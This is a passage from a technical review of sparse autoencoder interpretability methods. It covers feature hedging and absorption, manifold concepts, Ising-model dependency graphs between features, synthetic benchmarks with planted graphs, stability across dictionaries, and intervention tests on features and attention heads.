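Absorption requires a feature for each of the two concepts. When the SAE has room for only one feature, a different distortion occurs, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls *hedging*. The paper describes SAEs with a single feature, trained on data with two concepts. When the concepts were independent, the feature represented the more common one correctly. When the second concept occurred only with the first, in a fifth of the first's appearances, the feature's direction contained about a quarter as much of the second concept as of the first. When the second concept was more common when the first was absent, the feature's direction contained a negative amount of the second.

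The reconstruction error causes hedging. In the hierarchical case the first concept is present 25 percent of the time and the second 5 percent, so the average products of their activations are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 0.05\\ 0.05 & 0.05\end{pmatrix}$$

If we ignore biases and the sparsity penalty, the single direction with the smallest squared error is this matrix's leading eigenvector, which is proportional to $(1,\ 0.24)$. A stronger sparsity penalty does not help here, because mixing in the second concept never makes the feature fire more often.

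Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso measured hedging in Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 features to trained SAEs, continuing the training, and calculating how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. They subtracted the movement along random directions as a baseline. Hedging was strongest in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer but still present at 65,536, the largest size they tested.

Hedging acts like a hidden common cause in a feature graph. If two features both contain part of a concept that has no feature of its own, their strengths rise together whenever that concept appears. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but makes absorption worse. Matryoshka SAEs train each nested part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own. This reduces absorption but increases hedging in the small inner dictionaries.

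### Why flat dictionaries lose hierarchy

Dorrell derives a condition that any two features must satisfy at an optimum of dictionary learning, the problem that SAEs approximately solve. Let $\theta_{12}$ be the angle between their decoder directions, and let $\tilde z_2$ be the strength of feature 2, shifted to have mean 0 and then scaled to have minimum −1. Then $-\cos\theta_{12}$ must lie within the range that $\tilde z_2$ takes on tokens where feature 1 is off. The same must hold with the features swapped.

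Let feature 1 be the broad one and feature 2 the narrow one. Without absorption, feature 2 is off whenever feature 1 is off, so $\tilde z_2$ is always $-1$ in those cases. The condition then requires $\cos\theta_{12}=1$, so a hierarchical pair with distinct directions cannot be optimal. After absorption, the broad feature's scaled strength ranges from $-1$ to 4 when the narrow one is off, and the narrow feature's ranges from $-1$ to 19 when the broad one is off. The cosine is 0.71, and $-0.71$ lies in both ranges, so the pair, which is now mutually exclusive, satisfies the condition.

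Dorrell's analysis covers ideal codes with a penalty on total strength, not the codes that a simple encoder computes. Real SAEs still met the conditions on their training data, but they increasingly failed them on text less similar to that data. A graph estimated on a different corpus therefore may not contain the same exclusions.

According to the conference abstract of *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, splitting can also eventually stop, in a dictionary that clusters the data along rays from the origin. If each token then activates only the feature for its own ray, no two features activate together and the support graph is complete, as it is under TopK.

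A high penalty can also remove the narrow features altogether. *HiPACE* (2026) considers a family such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as its children. Suppose $k$ children are active, and each has a component of length $\alpha$ that the family direction does not cover. Using only the family direction leaves an error of $k\alpha^2$ and takes one active feature, while separate features leave no error but take $k$. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active feature, the costs are equal at

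$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

and the family direction is cheaper above this value. *HiPACE* calls this absorption too, although it is the broad feature that replaces the narrow ones. In SAEs for the small language model Pythia-160m, the decoder directions followed the predicted ordering, including on word families held out from the analysis. For a graph, the result is that the children have no columns and become omitted causes.

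Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of concepts whose directions do not overlap too much, larger SAEs with the right sparsity recover more of those concepts, starting with the most common. Another theorem extends this to hierarchies, so a broad feature that disappears in a medium-sized SAE should return in a large enough one.

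*Dependency Graphs among Learned Features: When Sparse Estimation Recovers Them* tests the theory on two embedding models with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 percent of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had matches in the SAEs of all five larger sizes. In hierarchies of prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was highest at one of the two largest sizes, and some broad features did disappear and return.

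The two theories disagree because they limit activation in different ways. Dorrell's objective penalises every unit of activation, so a code that uses one feature in place of two always has a lower penalty. Peng and colleagues only cap the number of active features, so an extra feature adds no penalty below the cap. Their evidence comes from models that produce one vector for a whole text, so it is less certain that features of single tokens behave the same way. If they do, the sign of an edge depends on the size of the dictionary. The same two concepts could have no edge in a small SAE that lacks the narrow feature, an exclusion in a medium one, and an implication in a very large one.

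Even with a correct dictionary, an SAE may compute the wrong codes. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that unique recovery requires decoder directions with little overlap, and that whether SAEs learn such directions is poorly understood. The usual encoder, a single linear step followed by a threshold, may also be too simple to find the best sparse code. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) presents its negative result as a measure of the gap between what is recoverable in principle and what SAEs recover.

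### Curved concepts

Some concepts have no single direction to recover. Bhalla and colleagues studied concepts with continuous values, such as temperature, dates and colours, which trace curves or surfaces (which they call *manifolds*) in activation space. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week form a circle and the years form a helix. Moving an activation along such a curve, for instance from Wednesday towards Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the curves affect what the model does.

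Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold, each with its own pattern of Ising couplings:

- In *capture*, a small fixed group of features fires on every value of the concept, and their changing strengths trace the curve. The couplings are positive.
- In *shattering*, each feature fires only on its own stretch of the curve. The couplings are negative.
- In *dilution*, several overlapping features fire at each point, and different ones fire further along. The couplings are mixed.

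They summarise the signs within a group $G$ of features by

$$\rho(G)=\frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}}\sum_{a<b}\operatorname{sign}(J_{ab})$$

If seven features each fire on a different day of the week, all 21 pairs exclude each other and $\rho=-1$. If six features are spaced evenly around a circle and each covers a third of it, the six neighbouring pairs attract and the other nine exclude each other, so $\rho=(6-9)/15=-0.2$.

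Capturing a manifold takes at most as many features as there are dimensions in the flat space around it, which is two for a circle. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal encoder achieves capture if the decoder directions overlap little enough and some group of them spans that space. But the ideal encoder can use negative strengths, which an SAE cannot. With non-negative strengths, two directions reach only a wedge of less than half the plane. A circle centred on zero therefore needs at least three features, although each point on it needs at most two of them. So even a well-trained SAE tends to show some exclusion between the features that represent a closed curve.

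### Planted shapes and a language model

To test the theory, Bhalla and colleagues planted 48 shapes in a 128-dimensional space. The shapes were of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, with six versions of each. Every observation was the sum of one random point from each of four randomly chosen shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million observations, with $k$ from 3 to 25.

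Capture was best near $k=4$, the true number of shapes per observation. With smaller $k$, unrelated shapes shared features, and with larger $k$, many redundant features fired at each point.

They then tried to recover the shapes from the codes alone. They recorded each feature as on or off, fitted an Ising model by pseudo-likelihood, and chose the penalty with the EBIC at $\gamma=0.5$. They grouped the features with an algorithm that finds densely linked communities, using the absolute values of the couplings so that negative couplings counted as much as positive ones. The couplings formed blocks that matched the planted shapes, most clearly for $k$ between about 8 and 16, a range that did not include the setting with the best capture.

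This is good evidence that Ising couplings can group the pieces of a shape. The planted truth is a division into groups, so the result doesn't test individual edges. One reason Bhalla and colleagues give for using an Ising model is that it can tell pieces of one concept from different concepts that often occur together. The result doesn't show this, because they chose the four shapes at random, so no two occurred together more often than chance. The theorem they cite for reading couplings as conditional dependence also assumes that every on/off pattern is possible, but TopK rules some patterns out.

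For Llama 3.1 8B, they trained SAEs of five designs on 500 million tokens and analysed those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. On average, the reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as they added features, well beyond the number that capture would need, before it levelled off. They conclude that current SAEs mostly dilute manifolds. To represent calendar years, most SAEs learned some features for the last digit, each of which fires on every tenth year, and others for the decade. A graph of these features would have both positive and negative dependencies, because two digit features exclude each other, while a digit feature and a decade feature both fire only on years.

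Features from different SAEs matched poorly, but the codes matched well when the comparison used only points from one manifold. Edges between individual features may therefore fail to replicate across dictionaries even when the underlying manifold does.

Bhalla and colleagues also tested how well five measures of similarity between features separated three known concepts (colours, days and temperature), using the three best features for each. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation, the probability that one feature fires given that another does, separated the concepts most cleanly. Decoder similarity and the correlation of strengths failed. The test was small, with only nine pairs of features within concepts and 27 between them. It also gives no reason to prefer the Ising model, because the much simpler co-activation measure did about as well without accounting for any other features.

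The Ising method, applied to a whole BatchTopK SAE, found communities for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as one the researchers had not known about, for uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. They call such recovery "a workaround, not a solution" and warn that it is unreliable, because features that respond to several things blur the couplings.

### What these edges mean

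An edge between features for Monday and Tuesday correctly describes a dependence between their codes, but it does not show that two concepts interact. A single day-of-the-week feature with seven levels would have carried the same information without an edge.

A concept split into $m$ mutually exclusive features can contribute up to $m(m-1)/2$ such edges, which is 21 for the days of the week and 66 for the months. A graph can therefore look modular even when the underlying concepts are all independent, and part of the modular structure in the graphs over Gemma Scope features could arise this way. Because exclusions between rare features are hard to detect, a graph estimated from a few million tokens may include the edges between overlapping parts of a diluted concept but miss those between exclusive parts.

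An analyst cannot tell from activation counts alone whether two mutually exclusive features are parts of one concept. Features for Monday and Tuesday could have the same joint firing rates as features for two unrelated topics that never share a token. The analyst needs other evidence, such as a smaller SAE that has one feature in place of the two, or activations that form a continuous curve from one feature's tokens to the other's. It is also evidence of a shared concept if both features have similar links to the rest of the graph.

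### Groups of features as nodes

One remedy is to draw edges between groups of features instead of single features. Tugnait (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Graph Estimation with Sparse-Group Non-Convex Penalties*, treats each node as a vector of $m$ variables. For Gaussian data, two nodes have no edge exactly when the whole $m\times m$ block $\Theta^{(q\ell)}$ of the precision matrix that links them is zero. In its lasso form, the estimator adds this penalty to the Gaussian misfit:

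$$\alpha\lambda\sum_{i\ne j}|\Theta_{ij}| + (1-\alpha)\,m\lambda\sum_{q\neq\ell}\big\|\Theta^{(q\ell)}\big\|_F$$

The norm in the second sum is the square root of the sum of the block's squared entries. The second sum sets every entry of a weak block to zero, while the first sets individual entries to zero in the remaining blocks.

Grouping helps most when a dependence is spread thinly over many pairs. Suppose each group has three features, so that a block has nine entries, with independent Gaussian errors. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a single entry tested alone must exceed 4.4 standard errors to be detected, while a block of nine needs a root mean square of only 2.1 standard errors. If only one entry in the block is non-zero, grouping makes detection harder, because that entry must be about 6.3 standard errors.

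Group nodes also remove some of the earlier problems. It matters less which near-duplicate the lasso arbitrarily selects, because the edge joins the same two groups either way. In the absorption example, putting the broad and narrow features into one node leaves a single correct edge to the third feature, but the graph no longer shows that the third concept depends only on the broad one.

Tugnait's theory covers graph recovery both with and without an incoherence-type condition. In his simulations, a non-convex logarithmic penalty recovered graphs much better than the lasso. The theory assumes Gaussian data and groups of equal size that are known in advance, and neither assumption suits SAE codes. If the analyst forms the groups from estimated couplings, the strongest edges necessarily fall within groups and are missing from the graph between them. The groups should be estimated from different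 text than the edges between them.

### Dictionaries that learn structure

Another remedy is to change the SAE's encoder. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) replace the usual one-step encoder with *matching pursuit*, which picks the feature that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what is left. A child feature then only has to represent what remains after its parent is subtracted. They tested it on 11 synthetic top-level concepts, three of which had three children each, making 20 concepts in all. Ordinary and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents. A Matryoshka SAE kept the hierarchy but gave siblings spurious negative similarities. Only matching pursuit recovered both the hierarchy and the similarities among siblings, as long as the siblings were not too similar.

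This success did not carry over to the language model GPT-2 small. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) found that matching pursuit reconstructed that model's activations best but did worse than a plain TopK SAE on both absorption and splitting. Sequential selection may also add exclusions of its own, because after one of two similar features has fired, little remains in its direction for the other to explain.

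Cao and colleagues build the hierarchy into their Tree SAE. Each feature below the top level has one parent and can fire only if that parent fires. But a feature can be active whenever another fires without being a meaningful parent. In one of their examples, a feature with no clear meaning fired on 20 percent of tokens and so covered almost all the firings of many unrelated features. In another, a feature for expressions of time was weakly active wherever a feature for American political parties fired. They therefore train the Tree SAE so that the parent and child directions both contribute to the child's concept. It produced many more pairs that met both the firing and direction criteria than other SAEs did, and its absorption was about as low as a Matryoshka SAE's. It also had more features that never fire.

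A tree allows only one parent per feature. The adaptive graph SAE of Shen and colleagues allows several, and alternates between estimating the graph and retraining the dictionary to fit it. If a child's direction contains an amount $\delta$ of a parent's direction, the method adds $\delta z_c$ to the parent's strength $z_p$, where $z_c$ is the child's strength. In the absorption example, $\delta=1/\sqrt2$ and $z_c=\sqrt2$, so the inactive parent's strength goes from 0 back to 1. One such update on a trained SAE lowered absorption from 42 to 28 percent.

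The method recovered every parent set on a synthetic graph of 24 features, of which eight had no parents, eight had one and eight had two. An ordinary SAE also learned all 24 features, so learning the right features is not enough to recover the relations between them. Shen and colleagues then compared several methods on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. In the table, HSAE is another SAE that learns a single-parent hierarchy. A relation is valid overall if it predicts activity on new text, adds information beyond the parents, and is judged sensible by a language model without being told which method produced it.

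| Method | Absorption score (lower is better) | Sensible, one parent | Sensible, several parents | Valid overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, graph added afterwards | 51.4 | 69% | 58% | 41% |
| Matryoshka SAE, graph added afterwards | 12.7 | 30% | 35% | 25% |
| HSAE | 10.2 | 57% | not applicable | 51% |
| Tree SAE | 5.1 | 23% | not applicable | 19% |
| Adaptive graph SAE | 9.2 | 77% | 75% | 70% |

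The Tree SAE did best on its creators' test of hierarchy and worst on this one. The groups used different language models, and each group's test resembles what its own method optimises. Cao and colleagues checked how well parent and child directions match the child's concept, and their training encourages that match. Two of Shen and colleagues' three criteria are close to those that build their graph. The language model's judgments are more independent, and the adaptive graph SAE beats an ordinary SAE on them by 8 percentage points for single parents and 17 for several parents.

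These graphs also need to be read differently from an estimated conditional-dependence graph. In a Tree SAE, a child can fire only with its parent, which guarantees a dependence before any text is analysed, so comparing the edge with shuffled data would be uninformative. Strong relations can also make conditional estimation difficult. In Shen and colleagues' legal example, a feature for appellants fired on 442 of the 448 tokens where its three parents were all active, and on only 42 other tokens among 4.9 million. Because the parents almost determine the child, the child's other edges are hard to estimate.

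## Testing the procedure on data whose graph is known

Shrinkage, hidden causes, pooled documents and split concepts can all add false edges to a feature graph. Nobody can count these edges on a real language model, because nobody knows the true graph. But a researcher can generate data from a known graph, run the whole procedure from SAE training to edge selection, and count the mistakes.

### A test in six steps

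1. Choose a sparse graph over, say, 256 features and an Ising model whose non-zero couplings are its edges. Set the fields so that every feature fires rarely.
2. Draw supports by Gibbs sampling, which updates one feature at a time using its firing probability given all the others. Give each active feature an independent random strength, so that the strengths add no edges.
3. Assign each feature a random direction in a space of, say, 64 dimensions. Add up the directions of the active features, weighted by their strengths, to get a synthetic activation vector.
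4. Train an SAE on many such vectors.
5. Match learned features to true ones with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine similarity. Count a true feature as recovered if its match exceeds a cutoff such as 0.9.
6. Estimate the graph from the SAE's codes and compare the edges between recovered features with the planted ones.

Thresholding Gaussian variables drawn with a sparse precision matrix adds edges that the planted graph lacks, and the test would penalise an estimator for finding them. Step 2 therefore uses a different sampling method, although thresholding would be easier.

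A bad score in step 6 can come from the estimator or the dictionary. To separate the two, the researcher can run the estimator three times and score the same pairs of recovered features each time. The first run uses the true activations of all 256 features, so any errors come from the estimator. The second uses the true activations of the recovered features only, so any extra errors come from the omitted features. The third uses the SAE's codes, which adds the effects of absorption and of missed and false firings. If precision went from 0.95 to 0.90 to 0.40 over the three runs, a better estimator would help very little.

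A planted graph with no edges is a useful control because mixing features into fewer dimensions can create dependence by itself. Suppose A and C fire independently, their directions have a cosine of 0.3, and the encoder row for A equals A's direction. When C fires alone with strength 5, it adds 1.5 to the raw value of A's feature. If the threshold is 1, A's feature fires whenever C fires at that strength, so the codes are dependent even though the concepts A and C are independent.

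The strongest planted edges may be missing from the estimated graph because the SAE failed to learn the features they connect. In experiments with one SAE training algorithm, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) found that the share of recovered features fell sharply as their co-occurrence approached a critical level. The test should therefore cover a range of edge strengths.

### Scoring a graph with few edges

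*Precision* is the share of estimated edges that are in the planted graph, and *recall* is the share of planted edges that are in the estimate. *Sign accuracy* is the share of edges in both graphs whose estimated sign is correct. It matters because absorption can turn an implication into an exclusion, and precision and recall would still count that edge as correct.

*Differentiable Structure Learning and Causal Discovery for General Binary Data* (2025) defines the *structural Hamming distance* as the number of edges one must add, delete or reverse to turn the estimated graph into the true one. Undirected edges cannot be reversed, so here the distance is the number of false edges plus the number of missing ones.

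Overall accuracy, the share of pairs classified correctly, is misleading when edges are rare. With 256 features and three neighbours per feature on average, the planted graph has 384 edges among 32,640 pairs.

| Estimate | True edges found | False edges | Precision | Recall | Distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edges at all | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 384 | 98.8% |
| Loose | 300 | 500 | 38% | 78% | 584 | 98.2% |
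| Strict | 300 | 30 | 91% | 78% | 114 | 99.7% |

The empty graph is more accurate than the loose estimate, even though the loose estimate found most of the true edges. The distance ranks them the same way, since accuracy is one minus the ratio of the distance to the number of pairs. Precision and recall avoid this problem because neither counts the pairs that are correctly left unjoined. Random guessing would have a precision of 1.2 percent here, so even the loose estimate is about 32 times as precise as chance.

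Curves that plot recall against the false-positive rate also make estimates of sparse graphs look too accurate. The loose estimate joins only 1.6 percent of the unconnected pairs, yet most of its edges are false. *Latent kinetic Ising models of neural spike trains* (2026) uses the area under such a curve to score recovered couplings among 100 simulated neurons. It draws the true couplings from a Laplace distribution and sets the smallest to zero. About half remain non-zero, so the problem barely arises there.

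If the strength of an edge matters as well as its presence, the researcher can also measure the relative error of the estimated couplings. *Spatially Resolved Reconstruction of Ising Couplings in Tunable Colloidal Artificial Spin Lattices* (2026) uses this measure and notes that it rises with smaller datasets and stronger couplings. Two methods can therefore be compared only on the same planted couplings and the same amount of data.

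The kinds of false edge an estimator produces also help show why it fails. Shen and colleagues' synthetic test included 32 decoy relations, such as features that were only correlated and ancestors that were not direct parents. Their method rejected all 32, while two SAEs that learn trees rejected 28 and 25. For a conditional-dependence graph, the equivalent is to count false edges between features that share a neighbour separately from those between distant features. Many errors of the first kind suggest that the estimator is failing to remove indirect links. A plain co-activation graph with the same number of edges should be scored too, to check whether conditioning improves accuracy.

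### What existing benchmarks plant

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is the largest ready-made source of data whose graph is known. Its standard configuration places 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with firing rates that follow a power law and about 34 features active per sample. Users can change the correlations, the hierarchy and how much the directions overlap.

The benchmark creates correlations by drawing one Gaussian variable per feature and cutting it at the threshold that gives the intended firing rate. The Gaussian variables have the correlation matrix

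$$\Sigma = FF^\top + \operatorname{diag}(\delta)$$

where $F$ has 25 columns of small random numbers. This is the sparse-plus-low-rank model with no direct edges, since the variables are independent given 25 hidden factors. If an analyst conditions on the other variables instead, almost every pair is dependent, but with so many variables a typical partial correlation is only about 0.0003. These correlations can test whether a method mistakes hidden causes for edges, but they give it no sparse graph to find.

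The hierarchy is more useful for this purpose. It arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A child can fire only when its parent does, and at most one child of each parent can fire at a time. With the random correlations switched off, these rules imply a graph of the supports with 10,752 edges between parents and children and 16,128 between siblings. Together, these edges connect 0.02 percent of all pairs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure reconstruction, the recovery of directions, sparsity, and how well each learned feature's firing predicts that of its closest true feature, but they do not score edges.

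On this last measure, the best SAE design reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of about 0.88. Logistic regressions trained on the true labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained the information. Allowing more active features raised recall but lowered precision.

A score of 0.88 is low for a feature that has to account for the correlation between two others. If precision and recall are both 0.88, the reliability of a rare feature is about 0.77. In the chain with correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.64, a middle feature with that reliability leaves a false partial correlation of 0.29 between the ends, compared with 0.46 for each true edge. With the precision and recall of the logistic regressions, the false partial correlation would be 0.08. Both calculations of the false correlation assume that the firing errors are unrelated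 to the two end features.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* reports much worse recovery. Its data have 256 features, grouped into 128 pairs, in 64 dimensions. In a chosen fraction of the pairs (the nesting fraction), one feature fires only when the other does, so the data contain a planted graph of separate edges. The experiment used ReLU SAEs with a penalty on total strength, in ten combinations of nesting fraction, penalty and dictionary size, with 20 random starts each. A run counted as a recovery only if every true feature had its own learned direction with a cosine of at least 0.95.

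None of the 200 runs met this standard. None merged two features into one direction either, although theory predicts such merging for nested pairs in a simpler setting. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the codes had 10 to 28 times the true density of active features. Even in the best combination, only 3.6 percent of features had a match on average. Doubling the training time changed almost nothing. A further 3,300 runs with a standard optimiser, covering all 165 combinations, produced no recoveries or merges. With so few matches, the chance that both ends of a planted edge are matched is around 0.1 percent, so there would be almost no edges to score.

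The SAE design may explain much of this. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic data from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active per sample. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. When firing rates varied widely, which is more realistic, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other three between 7 and 9 percent, although all four explained about 71 percent of the variance.

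If edges were spread evenly over the features, a dictionary that recovered 43 percent of the features would contain both ends of 18 percent of the edges, and one that recovered 8 percent would contain both ends of 0.6 percent. TopK is clearly the best method for finding features in this test, but it is awkward for estimating their graph because fixing the number of active features makes every pair of supports conditionally dependent.

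No published test appears to have scored a conditional-dependence graph estimated from SAE codes against a planted graph. Shen and colleagues scored directed sets of parents over 24 features, and Bhalla and colleagues used an Ising model to recover 48 planted shapes, which are groups rather than edges. The tools for such a test exist, and compute is not the obstacle, since SynthSAEBench generates about 300,000 samples per second on one graphics processor.

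### False connections between simulated neurons

In a closely related test from neuroscience, Das and Fiete (2020) simulated networks of neurons with known wiring and tried to infer the wiring from the activity. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) describes the neurons as forming a ring, each with the same pattern of connections to the others. Das and Fiete varied only the overall strength of these connections.

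When the connections were strong, the network produced its own patterns of activity, and neurons without a direct connection became highly correlated. Many different inference methods then wrongly inferred connections between them. Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) states that the bias remains with any amount of data and with every neuron recorded, so neither noise nor hidden neurons can explain it. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) attributes the bias to a mismatch between the process that generates the data and the statistical model used for inference.

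*Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* achieved better results on a simulated random network of 1,000 neurons, recovering its wiring with less than 1 percent of pairs misclassified "under ideal conditions". This score measures overall accuracy, so how informative it is depends on how many pairs are connected. If only 1 percent were, an estimate with no connections at all would score about as well.

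The lesson about mismatch applies to SAE codes, which follow neither a Gaussian nor an Ising model exactly. Drawing supports from an Ising model and then fitting an Ising model tests the estimator in its best case, so the researcher should also plant the same graph with a different kind of dependence, such as one where a feature's strength influences whether its neighbours fire. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* describes another source of bias. Common procedures for estimating couplings produce systematic errors when several settings of a model's parameters fit equally well, and selecting the relevant parameters before estimating their values reduces these errors.

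Other parts of the neural case do not carry over. A connection between neurons is physical, while an edge between two features of one SAE is a statistical relation. Two unconnected neurons could be conditionally dependent at a given moment, so some of the connections Das and Fiete count as false might be correct edges in a conditional-dependence graph. The strong feedback in their ring also has no close counterpart within one pass through a language model, which runs from the first layer to the last. However, SAEs do contain highly correlated features that are not directly related, and Das and Fiete's methods failed when unconnected neurons were highly correlated.

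### Agreement between dictionaries

For a real model, the closest available check is to train another SAE on the same layer and see whether the same edges appear. An edge can be compared only if both of its features have counterparts in the other SAE, and many features have none. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random initialisation. Only 42 percent of the features had a counterpart in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder. With 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 percent. Overlap fell as the dictionary grew and as more features were active per token.

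With these figures, 18 and 9 percent of edges would have both ends in the second dictionary if edges were spread evenly. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured stability more precisely by training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and repeated the measurement for other designs. In the table, a stable feature has a close match in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and an unstable one in at most 5 percent. The last column is the square of the stable share.

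| SAE design, 16,384 features | Active per token | Stable | Unstable | Pairs with both features stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 81% | 0.3% | 66% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62% | 3% | 38% |
| TopK | 32 | 62% | 5% | 38% |
| TopK | 64 | 52% | 10% | 27% |

Unstable features fired less than half as often as stable ones on average, so the edges that are hardest to estimate also tend to be hardest to check. The ReLU SAE was the most stable but explained less of the variance.

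To compare the graphs from two SAEs fairly, a researcher estimates both from the same text, with the same number of edges, and compares only matched features. With 1,000 matched features and 1,500 edges in each graph, about five edges would agree by chance. The researcher also needs an upper reference, the agreement between two graphs estimated from the same SAE on different samples of documents. If 1,200 edges agree within the same SAE and 700 agree between SAEs, changing the dictionary accounts for the difference of 500.

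An edge can also fail this check when the two SAEs divide the same region of activation space differently. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this by planting 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, while those in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features of different runs also spanned similar subspaces. For such features, it is more reasonable to compare edges between groups than edges between individual features.

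Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how much looser matching helps, although for attribution graphs rather than dependence graphs. Matching each feature to at most one counterpart reproduced 22 percent of a graph's squared weight in a second SAE, while writing each feature as a combination of several counterparts reproduced 57 percent. The figure was 85 percent for the features active in the first SAE, but fell to 47 percent when the second graph kept only its own active features. Most of that loss involved features just below the activation cutoff. Support graphs may be fragile in the same way, because a small difference between two encoders can change whether a feature counts as active.

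Changing only the random seed is a cleaner first check than changing the SAE's width or sparsity. Changing width or sparsity is a harsher test, but a failure is harder to interpret because a wider SAE may split a feature or absorb part of it, which changes the true graph of the codes. Public SAEs may not allow the seed check. Paulo and Belrose report, from correspondence with the team that trained Gemma Scope, that every SAE in that collection started from the same seed, so agreement among them may overstate how well a graph would replicate.

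Agreement also cannot reveal errors that both dictionaries share. Two SAEs with the same sparsity rule can both absorb a broad concept, such as the document's topic, so that neither table of codes has a column for it. Readable labels do not show that the features are right either. Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of their SAEs at random values and still obtained an interpretability score of 0.87, against 0.90 after full training. Estimating a graph from one of these partly random SAEs is an easy control, because any modular structure that also appears there does not depend on having learned the right features.

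## Testing edges by intervention

An edge can pass all of these tests even if neither feature influences the other. One feature *influences* another if setting the first to a new value in the network changes the second. A table of codes records features only as they occur in ordinary text, without any such changes, so even a perfect estimate of conditional dependence can't establish influence. To test for it, a researcher has to change a feature and run the network again.

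### Correct edges without influence

An SAE's encoder computes all its features at once, so an edge between two of them never means that one influences the other. Suppose feature P in layer 5, or some property of the text, drives both A and C in layer 12, and the table covers only layer 12. The correct graph joins A and C unless the other layer 12 features account for that shared cause. Removing A still leaves C unchanged, because the removal affects only later layers.

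Testing such an edge by subtracting A's contribution from the activation vector and rerunning the encoder measures only how much the SAE's own directions overlap, regardless of what the model does with the two concepts. The subtraction changes C's raw value by $-z_A\,w_C^\top d_A$, where $z_A$ is A's strength, $d_A$ its decoder direction and $w_C$ the encoder row of C.

Adding a later layer to the table creates more edges of this kind, because conditioning on a common effect makes its causes dependent. Let A and B be independent features with variance 1 in an earlier layer, and let the later feature C be $A+B$ plus independent noise with variance 1. In the order A, B, C, the precision matrix is

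$$\Theta=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&-1\\1&2&-1\\-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The partial correlation between A and B is $-0.5$, and each has a partial correlation of 0.71 with C. All three edges are correct, but removing A changes only C. One variable can also influence another without an edge between them. In the earlier example of exact cancellation, raising $X_1$ by one unit raises $X_2$ by 0.64.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a more general limit. Let $F(x)$ be an output that the model computes from the activation vector $x$, and let $\zeta$ be a direction along which the recorded vectors never vary. For any recorded vector $x_1$, the function

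$$F_\zeta(x)=F(x)+\zeta^\top(x-x_1)$$

equals $F$ on all the recorded data, so every correlation, regression or dependence graph is the same for both functions. But an intervention that moves $x$ along $\zeta$ has different effects on them. If the average change lies partly outside the recorded variation, the data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. The output could also be the raw value of a later feature, so the argument covers edges between layers. It has less force for a large corpus, whose activations may vary in every direction, than for the groups of at most eleven prompts that Guo and colleagues used in their evaluation.

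They also measured the gap in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They removed single features and tried to predict the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. When the change was not zero, a gradient, which measures the model's local sensitivity, predicted its sign in 91 to 97 percent of cases. A regression of the output on the feature's activation predicted the sign in only 17 to 35 percent. The regression used only the activation at the last token, and the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong, which helps explain why it did worse than chance. Regressions on activations averaged over all positions eliminated most of these zero predictions but still overstated the effects.

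### Removing groups of attention heads

Xu tested whether groups found through Ising couplings matter to a model. The units were *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, rather than SAE features. For each of 2,000 inputs, Xu recorded every head's largest attention weight at one position, marked it as above or below that head's median, and fitted an Ising model to these binary values by logistic regression. The regression penalized squared coefficients, so no coupling was exactly zero. An algorithm then divided the heads into communities by the absolute size of their couplings.

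In each test, Xu removed the heads in one community by setting their outputs to zero. Five random sets of the same number of heads served as controls. A community passed if removing it raised the loss (the penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability), lowered both accuracy and the correct token's *logit* (its score before conversion to a probability), and did clearly more damage than removing the control sets. Xu tested Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B, which has expert subnetworks. The inputs were either natural text or synthetic sequences with a repeated pattern to continue.

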